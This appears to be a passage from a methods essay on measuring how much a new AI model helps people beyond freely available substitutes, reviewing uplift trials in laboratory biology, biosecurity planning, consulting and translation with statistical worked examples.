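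Even the 0.10 is hard to interpret, because people who were equally proficient at the end may have differed at the start. Someone who became proficient with the weaker model was probably more capable to begin with than someone who became proficient with the better one, so comparing the two loses the balance that random assignment provided.

A questionnaire at the end of a trial can cause the same mistake, because using AI changes how people answer. After their sessions, participants in the study by Shao and colleagues thought AI could work more independently than they had thought before, but they did not want it to have more independence in work they found meaningful. A team that wants to adjust for such beliefs has to ask about them before participants start the trial.

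### Replaying prompts

Although researchers shouldn't remove the effect of adaptation from the total, they can estimate how large it is by running one group's prompts on the other group's model. Let Q(a, x) be the quality of the output when model a runs prompts x, where xₘ are prompts that people wrote for the new model and xᵣ are prompts they wrote for the replacement. Then

Q(m, xₘ) − Q(r, xᵣ) = [Q(m, xᵣ) − Q(r, xᵣ)] + [Q(m, xₘ) − Q(m, xᵣ)]

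The first bracket, the model part, compares the two models on the same prompts. The second, the adaptation part, compares the two sets of prompts on the new model. Only Q(m, xᵣ) requires a replay, because the trial has already produced the other results.

Jahani and colleagues did this in December 2023 with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, in the image experiment used earlier as an example of a crossed design. They randomly assigned each person one of 15 pictures and gave them 25 minutes to try at least ten times to recreate it. They paid each person $4, and the best 20% got another $8. Because the same prompt can produce different images, they generated ten from each prompt and averaged the images' similarity to the target.

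The formula changes the model before the prompts, so its two parts are the roughly equal shares given earlier. The evidence for the adaptation part is weaker (p = 0.024) because it compares prompts written by different people, while the model part compares the same prompts on two models.

People wrote prompts for DALL-E 3 that were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over successive attempts. They were also more likely to refine an earlier prompt than to start again. An analyst who adjusted for prompt length would have removed some of the benefit of DALL-E 3.

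Jahani and colleagues expected skilled users to gain more from adapting their prompts, but found no clear evidence of this. The total gain was smaller for people with higher scores. The published coefficients imply that it fell from about 0.021 in the lowest tenth to 0.011 in the highest, assuming the tenths are numbered from 10 to 100, which fits the average. But participants took no skill test beforehand, so they were grouped by their performance in the experiment itself. The result is therefore better evidence of how the range of scores narrowed than of who would gain from an upgrade.

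These models are now several generations old, and the study covered one upgrade and a single short session. The roughly equal split it found shouldn't be applied to language models, but its method can be used to study them, at least on tasks where each prompt stands alone.

### Training people to use the model

A trial can also change participants' proficiency with AI directly by training some of them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this in their 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, published in *Organization Science* in 2026. Consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to write prompts.

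Of the participants, 385 answered 18 creative, analytical and writing questions about developing a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. For this second task, the researchers hid important details in interview notes so that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if people simply handed it the materials.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
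|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe project, training improved quality by a further 0.18 points (p = 0.014), only 13% of the gain from GPT-4 itself. On the brand case, people with GPT-4 and training were wrong more often than people with GPT-4 alone, by 11 percentage points, although their arguments were more coherent. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08) and comes from a single case, but it is still a reason not to assume that training always helps. People with training also finished faster, so they may have learned to write better prompts without learning when to check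 the answers.

Because the experiment compared GPT-4 with no AI, it can't show how training affects value above replacement. To measure that, a trial needs both trained and untrained people using each model, the new one and the free one. If training adds 0.05 to the score with both models, the new model's value above replacement stays the same. A team that trained only the people using the new model would wrongly credit the model with that 0.05.

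### Skill now and skill after a year of practice

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI today from how well they would perform after a few years of getting better at using it. Most trials measure current performance, although safety decisions often depend on performance after practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* that research has paid too little attention to human learning.

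Even if neither model changes over a year, a new model's value above replacement can fall as people practice. Their scores with the new model will usually rise, but their scores with the free one may rise more.

| | Free model | New model | Value above replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After a year, if people learn to work around the free model's weaknesses | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
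| After a year, if most of what they learn works only with the new model | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Both forecasts predict the same score with the new model, so testing only skilled users of that model couldn't show which forecast is correct.

Operators' current skill is the better guide when a company can soon reverse its decision, such as when it offers a model to a few customers for three months. Researchers can also measure current skill directly. But if a developer is about to publish a model's weights, which it can never withdraw, the skill people may have in a year matters more. In that case, a small value above replacement among beginners would be weak evidence that the release will make little difference.

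Researchers could estimate the later value by giving people several weeks of practice, with equal time on each model, and testing them at intervals. The results would show whether the gap between the models was growing or shrinking, though projecting that trend to a full year would require some guesswork. Such a trial would be expensive, and participants might drop out.

A cheaper option is to recruit people who have already used AI heavily for a year and assign them at random to the two models. They will have practiced on older models, so they may need to unlearn some habits. They also chose to use AI that much, probably in part because they were good at it, so an average user might not reach the same level with the same practice.

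## What can trials without a language model in the comparison arm show?

Trials of biological and chemical misuse have mostly compared people who have a language model with people who have only web search, so they measure uplift over no model. These results can still help a developer decide whether to withhold a model. If people perform at least as well with the free substitute as with web search alone, the model's value above replacement can be no larger than its uplift over no model.

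### The upper limit and its condition

The proof only rearranges the identity given earlier. Leaving out the tools and skill, which stay the same throughout,

value above replacement = [Y(m) − Y(0)] − [Y(r) − Y(0)]

The first bracket is the new model's uplift over no model, and the second is the free model's. If people do at least as well with the free model as with no model, the second bracket is zero or more, so the new model's uplift over the free model is at most its uplift over no model. The same holds for ratios, because dividing the new model's success rate by a higher baseline gives a smaller ratio.

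These trials don't give a useful lower limit on the new model's value above replacement. In the running example, people succeed 30% of the time with search and 60% with the new model. If nobody has tested the free model, the success rate with it could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, so the new model's value above replacement could be anywhere from 30 percentage points to minus 40. Even if we assume that the new model is at least as good as the free one, the value could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points.

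These trials are therefore most informative when they find a small gain. If people score only 3 points higher with a new model than with search alone, they would score at most 3 points higher with it than with a free model, provided the free model doesn't lower scores below those with search alone. A 50-point gain over search is less informative, because the gain over the free model could be anywhere from zero to 50 points.

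Since trials produce estimates, the upper limit on value above replacement is the top of the confidence interval. If a trial's estimate is 3 points with an interval from −6 to 12, the value above replacement could be as high as 12. The bottom of the interval doesn't limit how low it could be.

The condition fails when people keep using a substitute that makes them worse at the task. METR's 2025 trial of software developers suggests that this can happen. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, so they had little reason to stop using it.

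Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without AI, 119 with a new model and 130 with an older free one. The new model's uplift over no model is -19 minutes, but its value above replacement is 11 minutes, because it is that much faster than the older model. Its value above replacement is therefore 30 minutes higher than its uplift, which was supposed to be the upper limit.

### A laboratory trial that found little

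*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the web alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

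Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which arm each result came from. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Difference with models, in percentage points | 95% interval |
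|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring liquids | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). If free models don't make novices perform worse, the models' value above replacement on this outcome was at most about 6.9 percentage points. That limit covers all the models together, and the limit for any one of them should be at least as low, since people who lost access to Claude would still have had ChatGPT and Gemini.

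A limit of 6.9 points is only partly reassuring, because a gain that size would double a success rate of 6.6%. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The results make gains that large unlikely, but with so few successes in either arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

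Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimates that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This ratio is for a single hypothetical task. The ratio for the primary outcome, completing all three core tasks, was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 that happens to have the same upper limit.

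If the condition holds, the models also multiplied success on a typical task by at most about 2.62 compared with a free model. The condition is most doubtful for assembling DNA, where the models often gave incorrect answers and the people using them succeeded slightly less often than those with only the web. A weaker free model might have misled novices even more.

The models seem to have helped people make progress without helping many of them finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were each reached by more people in the model arm than in the comparison arm. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. More of them might have finished if they had been given longer, so the upper limit applies only to what novices could do in eight weeks. It also applies only to models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have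 come out since.

### A trial of written and computer tasks that found a lot

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between having language models and having only the web. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each did longer tasks in just one of the two conditions. The time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

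Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure, which appeared in the earlier list of ratios, is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, so novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate. The odds ratio matches these figures, since odds of 0.05/0.95 are about 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of 18%.

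The gain was about 13 percentage points. Applying the two ends of the interval to the same 5% starting rate gives a range of roughly 7 to 22 points. The models' value above replacement was therefore at most about 22 points, and this trial can't exclude zero. The lower figure of 7 points is good evidence that the models beat web search, but not that they beat a free model.

One of the eight sets of tasks shows how a better baseline can reduce the measured uplift. Both groups received a research paper describing the main method they needed, and the average scores were 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that because participants had the paper, the task tested reading rather than searching for information. This is weak evidence, because only about 15 people did the task and their instructions accidentally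 left out a required section. But if a single document can remove most of the gap between the groups, a free model might do the same.

The models also often did better alone than with a novice. On questions about molecular biology techniques, novices with models scored 0.253, while the best model alone scored 0.492. Many participants would have done better copying the model's answers. If a free model also answers such questions well, copying from it would give people much of the same benefit, and the value above replacement would be far below 22 points.

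The sample and the assignment of conditions are also reasons for caution. Ten people produced almost all of the written answers, and they alternated between conditions in a fixed order rather than being randomly assigned to one for each task. Collecting many answers from each person gives a better estimate of how these ten people perform, but it doesn't make them more representative of novices.

### Amazon's trial

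Gupta and colleagues, whose definitions of generative and revisionist uplift appeared earlier, ran a much larger trial at Amazon. Non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, using either a model Amazon had not yet released or an ordinary search engine. The paper reports 527 "red teams", which seem to have been single participants, but the group sizes in its table add up to 531. The difference is unexplained but too small to matter.

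Each of the four domains had three groups of 35 to 49 participants.

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with search only | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with search only | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if, on at least one measure, both kinds of uplift were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and each was at least 10% of the scale. They report material uplift only in the radiological domain.

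The result for revision mixes the model's effect with the effect of a second day's work. Suppose experts rate a plan 40 out of 100 after the first day and 50 after a second day with the model. If a second day with a search engine would have brought it to 47, the model added only 3 points. Tiredness on the second day could instead make the comparison understate the model's effect.

Amazon could have separated these effects by inviting the control-only groups back for a second day with search. These groups had already written plans under the same conditions, so the second day would have required no new recruits. The comparison for writing new plans doesn't have this problem, because everyone in it worked for six hours on the first day.

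The radiological finding shows that the model helped more than a search engine, but not whether it helped more than a free chatbot. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters before release, and follow-up tests no longer found material uplift. These changes were a reasonable precaution, but their effect on what people could do depends on how much free models would have helped, which the trial didn't test.

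The results in the other three domains don't show that the model's value above replacement was small. Showing that would require a confidence interval with a low upper end, and the paper doesn't give intervals for its differences. The comparison for new plans had about 45 people with the model and 90 without it in each domain. By the usual formula, a trial of this size can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, and the minimum is higher after correction for multiple tests. The trial could easily have missed a smaller but still important effect.

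### Why laboratory and written tasks can give different answers

Part of the contrast between the laboratory trial and the computer-based one comes from the choice of scale. The gain of 13.6 percentage points in growing cells is about the same as the 13-point gain that Zhang and colleagues found. But 55% of people with only the web succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect model could not have multiplied their success rate by more than 1.8. A starting rate of 5% allows a ratio of up to 20.

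The choice of scale doesn't explain everything, though. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, and the odds ratio for growing cells was only about 1.8, compared with 4.16 in the computer-based trial. Most estimates for the other laboratory tasks were smaller in percentage points too.

A more important reason may be that people can submit a model's answer to a written question but have to carry out laboratory work themselves. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but the novice has to recognise them under a microscope. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Demonstrations may teach manual skills better than text does.

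Novices may also be unable to tell when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write biology benchmark questions in precise technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask or which part of an answer to doubt. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

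Time and feedback also matter. Someone with 90 minutes to answer a question may not find the right source by searching, while someone with eight weeks can watch videos, fail, and try again. The laboratory trial gave people in the search arm many chances to catch up, which could have reduced the models' advantage on tasks that people can learn by practice.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), an even smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had a similar design. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five with OpenAI's o1 and the web and five with the web alone. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour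 about a quarter of the time.

The results after a second attempt are unclear. Four of the five people with o1 had succeeded by then. The paper describes one further success in the other group, which would bring its total to two, but reports the total as three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group relied only on its assigned tools.

The study's most useful evidence is about how models fail in a laboratory. While preparing it, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem went away when they switched to o1, but people then complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. A written test that scores only the final answer would miss both problems.

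Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because these leave the most room for uplift to show. Such tasks are well suited to measuring uplift over no model, but they give only a weak upper limit on value above replacement. If 2% of people succeed with search and 52% with a new model, the limit is 50 percentage points, and a free model could account for nearly all of them. The approach can also fail if the task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds with the model either, as happened with the core tasks in the larger laboratory trial.

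### When the comparison arm secretly uses AI

Everything so far assumes that people assigned to work without a language model actually do so. Contamination is the use of AI by people in that arm. In the running example, suppose 40% of the comparison arm secretly use the free model and benefit from it as much as anyone else would. The arm's average success rate becomes

0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.38

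and the measured gap falls from 0.30 to 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22. The new model's uplift over no model is still 0.30 and its value above replacement is still 0.10, so the trial has measured neither. In general, if a share c of the comparison arm uses the free model,

measured gap = (1 − c) × uplift over no model + c × value above replacement

The gap moves from one quantity to the other as c rises from 0 to 1. If the researchers don't know c, they can't tell where the gap lies between the two. All three situations below produce a measured gap of 0.22.

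| Comparison arm secretly using the free model | Success with search | Success with the free model | Uplift over no model | Value above replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | Unknown | 0.22 | At most 0.22, if the free model does no harm |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If some people in the comparison arm use the free model, the measured gap is still an upper limit on value above replacement, because it lies between that value and uplift over no model. This limit is tighter than the one a clean trial would give, 0.22 instead of 0.30. If everyone in the comparison arm used the free model, the trial would measure value above replacement exactly, although the researchers would probably describe the result as uplift over no model.

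The measured gap may no longer be an upper limit on the value above replacement if people in the comparison arm secretly use the new model or an equally good one. If 80% of them do so, the arm's success rate becomes 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.54, and the measured gap is only 0.06, less than the true value above replacement of 0.10. In this example, the limit fails once more than two-thirds of the arm uses such a model. This is more likely to happen in a trial of a model that is already public than in a trial of an unreleased one.

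Removing people who admit to using AI can make the error worse. Suppose the 40% who used the free model found the task hardest and would have succeeded only 15% of the time with search, while the others succeed 40% of the time. The average with search would still be 0.30. But if the researchers drop the people who used AI, the comparison arm scores 0.40 and the gap shrinks to 0.20, further from the true gap of 0.30. Dropping them loses the benefit of randomisation, because the two arms no longer contain similar people.

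### Keeping AI out, and the cost of doing so

Hong and colleagues took unusually thorough precautions against AI use. People worked on study-supplied laptops and phones, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and AI answers in search results. Software recorded which sites and programs people used. At the end, 4 of the 76 people in the web-only arm said they had occasionally used AI for help, in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion.

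Contamination on this scale is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. If each of the four participants had gained 20 percentage points, the arm's average would have risen by about one point. But the count relies on people admitting that they broke the rules. Although the study prohibited homework on the laboratory tasks, a firewall could not stop participants from asking a chatbot at home during the eight weeks.

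Zhang and colleagues relied more on incentives. Most people who answered written questions were staff working in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat. The platform recorded every call to its own models but could not detect someone using another service. Participants had to choose Google's tab for ordinary web results to avoid AI answers, and could still see those answers if they forgot.

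Each of these precautions has a drawback. People on a flat hourly wage have less reason to cheat, but they may also try less hard than someone who really wants to succeed. Blocking email and messaging keeps out AI-written advice from friends, but it also removes human help that many people would have outside the trial. If such restrictions lower the score with search more than the score with the model, they raise the measured uplift, making it a looser upper limit on value above replacement.

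Researchers can also try to correct for contamination afterwards. If they know that 40% of the comparison arm used the free model and that it raises success by 0.20, they can add 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 to the measured difference and recover the full 0.30. But a trial with only two arms doesn't measure the free model's effect. A third arm that openly uses the free model would measure it, and would also measure value above replacement directly.

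### Fewer people will work without AI

Recruiting people for a comparison arm without AI can be difficult. When METR began repeating its developer trial in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Many of those who joined also held back some tasks, as described earlier. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also made recruitment harder, so the change doesn't come entirely from greater dependence on AI.

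In its 2026 account, METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because the data probably leave out the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

This kind of selection can also make the trial's upper limit too low. Suppose half of a population would gain 40 percentage points from a new model and half would gain 10, for an average of 25. If everyone in the first half declines to join because they might be assigned to work without AI, the trial will find an average gain of only 10. The model's average value above replacement across the whole population could still be 15, even if no free model does harm.

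Novices may remain easier to recruit for trials of laboratory work for a while, since they have no established way of doing it with AI. But those who agree to spend weeks without a chatbot may increasingly be people who rarely used one. And if people who normally rely on AI get out of practice at finding information on their own, their scores without it may fall. The measured uplift over having no model would then rise even if the new model were no better than earlier ones.

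## What do trials that compare two models show?

A trial can directly measure how much more a new model helps people than an older one by giving the two models to similar groups. The few such trials suggest that older models already provided much of the newer models' uplift over no model. Most of the estimates are rough, though, and an older model is not always the best substitute people could freely get.

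### Anthropic's virology trial

One of these trials appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company decided not to release to the general public. Biologists with PhDs but no expertise in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and checked them for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

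Twelve people worked with Mythos Preview, ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and six with only the internet. Anthropic also lists its previous trial of Opus 4.5, in which ten people had the model and 11 had only the internet. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 adds a figure for Opus 4.

| Model people used | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
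| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

Protocols from people using Mythos Preview had 2.3 fewer critical failures on average than protocols from people using Opus 4.6. The best protocol in each of these two groups had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

Anthropic calls the Mythos group's protocols significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but only "better on average" than those of the Opus 4.6 group. It doesn't give a confidence interval for the gap between the two models. With groups of 12 and 10 people, a gap of 2.3 failures would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation within each group were below about 2.6. If the standard deviation were 2, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 4.1, so Mythos Preview could be barely better than Opus 4.6 or much better.

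Anthropic doesn't explain how it assigned people to the groups. It probably reused the Opus 4.6 group from an earlier trial, because it had already reported that group's average of 6.6 in the card for that model. If so, nobody randomised participants between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some of the 2.3 gap could be due to differences in who took part or how strictly the graders marked.

The older results show how easily such differences can mislead. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but they also had three days instead of four. Across the three Opus models, the average number of failures fell as the time allowed increased, from 8.4 with two days to 6.6 with three and 5.6 with four. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences. The Mythos and Opus 4.6 groups both had three days, so at least the time limit doesn't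 affect the comparison between them.

Anthropic judged the result by an absolute standard, an average below 1.8 critical failures. The Mythos group missed it by a wide margin but would have met the standard of 4.5 used in earlier rounds, which Anthropic tightened in the Opus 4.6 card after consulting experts. Both standards depend only on Y(m, t, s), the score with the new model, so the verdict would be the same whether people averaged 5 or 12 failures with a free substitute.

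### Which comparisons isolate the model

The trial also had what Anthropic calls an agentic arm, in which Mythos Preview wrote the protocol five times without participants, using agent software with a wider set of tools. These protocols had three to five critical failures each, with an average of 4.0.

| Comparison | What differs | Gap in critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Mythos Preview and people with Opus 4.6 | The model, and possibly the participants and grading | 2.3 |
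| People with Mythos Preview and people with Opus 4.5 | The model and the days allowed | 1.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone with agent tools and people with Mythos Preview | The tools, and whether a person is involved | 0.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone with agent tools and people with Opus 4.6 | The model, the tools, and whether a person is involved | 2.6 |

Only the first comparison comes close to isolating the model, and none isolates the tools. The gap of 0.3 could mean that neither the agent tools nor the person made much difference, or that better tools made up for the loss of a helpful person. To tell which, Anthropic would need a group of people using Mythos Preview with the agent tools, as in the crossed design described earlier.

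*Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, reports that the trial's average rubric scores ranged from 0.27 for the internet-only group to 0.68 for the agentic runs. The difference of 0.41 is not uplift, because it compares people working without a model to a model working alone.

Comparing people who had Mythos Preview with people who had only the internet would measure uplift over no model, including the effect of the model's search and research tools. A personal wiki page, *claude mythos preview*, gives an internet-only average of 11.6 critical failures. The page is a weak source, and its figure for Opus 4.6 is slightly wrong. If 11.6 is right, people averaged 5.0 fewer failures with Opus 4.6 than with the internet alone, and a further 2.3 fewer with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 would then account for about two-thirds of Mythos Preview's uplift.

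### Why an earlier model may not be the replacement

The 2.3 is Mythos Preview's value above Opus 4.6. This equals its value above replacement only for people who would otherwise use Opus 4.6. The gain would be larger for people who can't afford Opus 4.6 and smaller for those who already use a better model than Opus 4.6 from another company. Developers find it convenient to compare a new model with their own previous one, but users can choose from every company's models.

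Sometimes few people have access to the earlier model. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A later trial that used it as the comparison would show technical progress at Anthropic, but most people never had Mythos Preview as an alternative.

Anthropic ran its uplift trials with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the public can't get the helpful-only version of either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The comparison best fits someone who has stolen both models or can get around the safeguards on both.

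Suppose people succeed at a task 60% of the time with a new model and 50% with the previous one, both without safeguards. The trial would show a gain of 10 percentage points. With safeguards on, the rates might fall to 38% and 34%, while people using a free open-weight model succeed 45% of the time. Someone who knows about the open model would use it whether or not the developer released the new one, so the release would not increase her chance of success.

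Anthropic's later releases make the public product even harder to compare with the tested one. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but adds filters on advanced biology. When the filters block a request, the latest Opus model answers it. For those requests, a trial of Mythos 5 without safeguards measures the effect of answers that Fable 5 users don't receive.

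An open-weight model avoids some of these problems because its developer can't restrict it later. Two experiments described earlier used one for comparison. In the study by Riedl and Weidmann, GPT-4o's 6-point advantage was over Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, so a stronger open model might have narrowed it. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, people were 14 seconds faster per task with GPT-3.5 than with the open CodeLlama-34b, a difference too small for that study to distinguish from chance.

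### Anthropic's other trials

The Opus 4.6 card describes another trial, in which 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. The people with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but their scores didn't differ significantly from those of people who had used Opus 4.5. This might suggest that the newer model added little beyond what Opus 4.5 did.

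But the trial was too small to show that. If ten people used each model, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so the new model could have offered a substantial improvement without producing a significant result. As in the virology trial, the Opus 4.5 results appear to come from an earlier group.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a different trial in which ten PhD biologists had up to 16 hours to develop a catastrophic scenario using the model. External experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plans could work. They found no plan that was both likely to succeed and developed with a lot of help from the model, and they considered the results similar to those for earlier models.

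Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison arm for this scenario trial, so the estimate of uplift rests on the experts' judgement of what people could have done without the model. The experts may be good at spotting flaws in a plan, but they never saw what similar people would have written with Opus 4.6 or a search engine. The trial therefore gives better evidence about whether the plans were dangerous than about what Mythos Preview added.

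Anthropic had earlier used a more conventional comparison, which measured only uplift over no model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a planning trial with groups of eight to ten people, one with basic internet resources and another that also had Claude without safeguards. The institute, a non-profit organisation that assesses AI developers, listed no human uplift trials for the other six companies it reviewed.

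Anthropic's later cards don't repeat the virology comparison. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests, reasoning that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview in the relevant areas. For Mythos 5, it ran human trials, but the list in its card does not include the virology trial or any group using an earlier model.

The Mythos 5 scenario trial had five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The earlier trial had individual biologists, so a change in the results could come from the model or from the extra people. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but the accuracy of those reports is hard to judge without a comparison group. Self-reports can be wrong, as in METR's trial, where developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

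In a chemistry trial, seven chemists had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift for the group with the model, but three people are very few for estimating what chemists can do without it.

In a plant biology exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Each team paired a biologist with a language-model expert. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists, and three specialized in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

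That may be true, but all six teams had Mythos 5, so the exercise compared levels of operator skill with the same assistant. The generalists might also have won with Opus 4.8, or they might have won because their language-model experts were better. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but this is again an estimate used in place of a comparison arm. A trial with an older model could test whether the newest one was needed to close the gap.

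### Professionals with models of different scale

Two experiments by the economist Ali Merali give better statistical evidence on ordinary work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 language models or to work without AI. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic and could earn a bonus for good work.

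On average, a translation took 601 seconds without AI and 414 seconds, or 31% less, with one of the models. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a further 12.3% reduction in time (p = 0.001) and with grades 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale.

Merali estimates from the fitted trend that a model trained with about a hundredth of the largest model's computation would provide 54.9% of the largest model's gains, and one trained with about a tenth would provide 72.8%. If people could freely use the smaller model, the largest model's value above replacement would be about 45% of its uplift over no model in the first case and about 27% in the second.

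The benefit also differed by skill. A tenfold increase in training computation reduced the time by 4.9% for translators who had been faster than the median on an initial task without AI, and by 21.1% for the others (p = 0.017). Everyone did this task before using the assigned model, so the grouping didn't depend on how well they did with it. But speed is only one part of translation skill, and slower translators had more time to save.

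For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a later experiment, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each person did a task from their own profession, such as analysing data or revising a report, with one of 13 models or no AI. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Everyone with a model used the same chat website, so the experiment comes close to isolating the model's effect when people use it with plain tools. Merali warns that the results may understate what current models can do, especially on jobs with several steps, because access to tools was limited.

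Merali reports that each year of progress in models reduced the time per task by about 8% (p ≈ 0.04). The calculation includes people who had no AI, as if they had used a model released in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Some of the 8% may therefore come from having a model at all, rather than from using one released a year later.

For example, suppose a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 minutes with each of three models, released one, two and three years after ChatGPT. If we put the no-AI group at year zero and fit a straight line to the four results, the line falls by six minutes a year, even though upgrading from one model to another saves no time.

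Merali's analysis of training computation includes only people who used AI, which makes it more relevant to value above replacement. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 6% less time, but this was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 16% less time to 6% more. The experiment would have needed about seven and a half times as many people to detect a 6% effect reliably.

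The results for quality are clearer. On tasks that people could complete without outside tools, access to AI raised the average grade from 3.52 to 4.34 out of 7. But a tenfold increase in training computation changed the grade by an estimated −0.03 points, with an interval from about −0.33 to 0.27. A much larger model therefore added at most about a quarter of a point over a smaller one.

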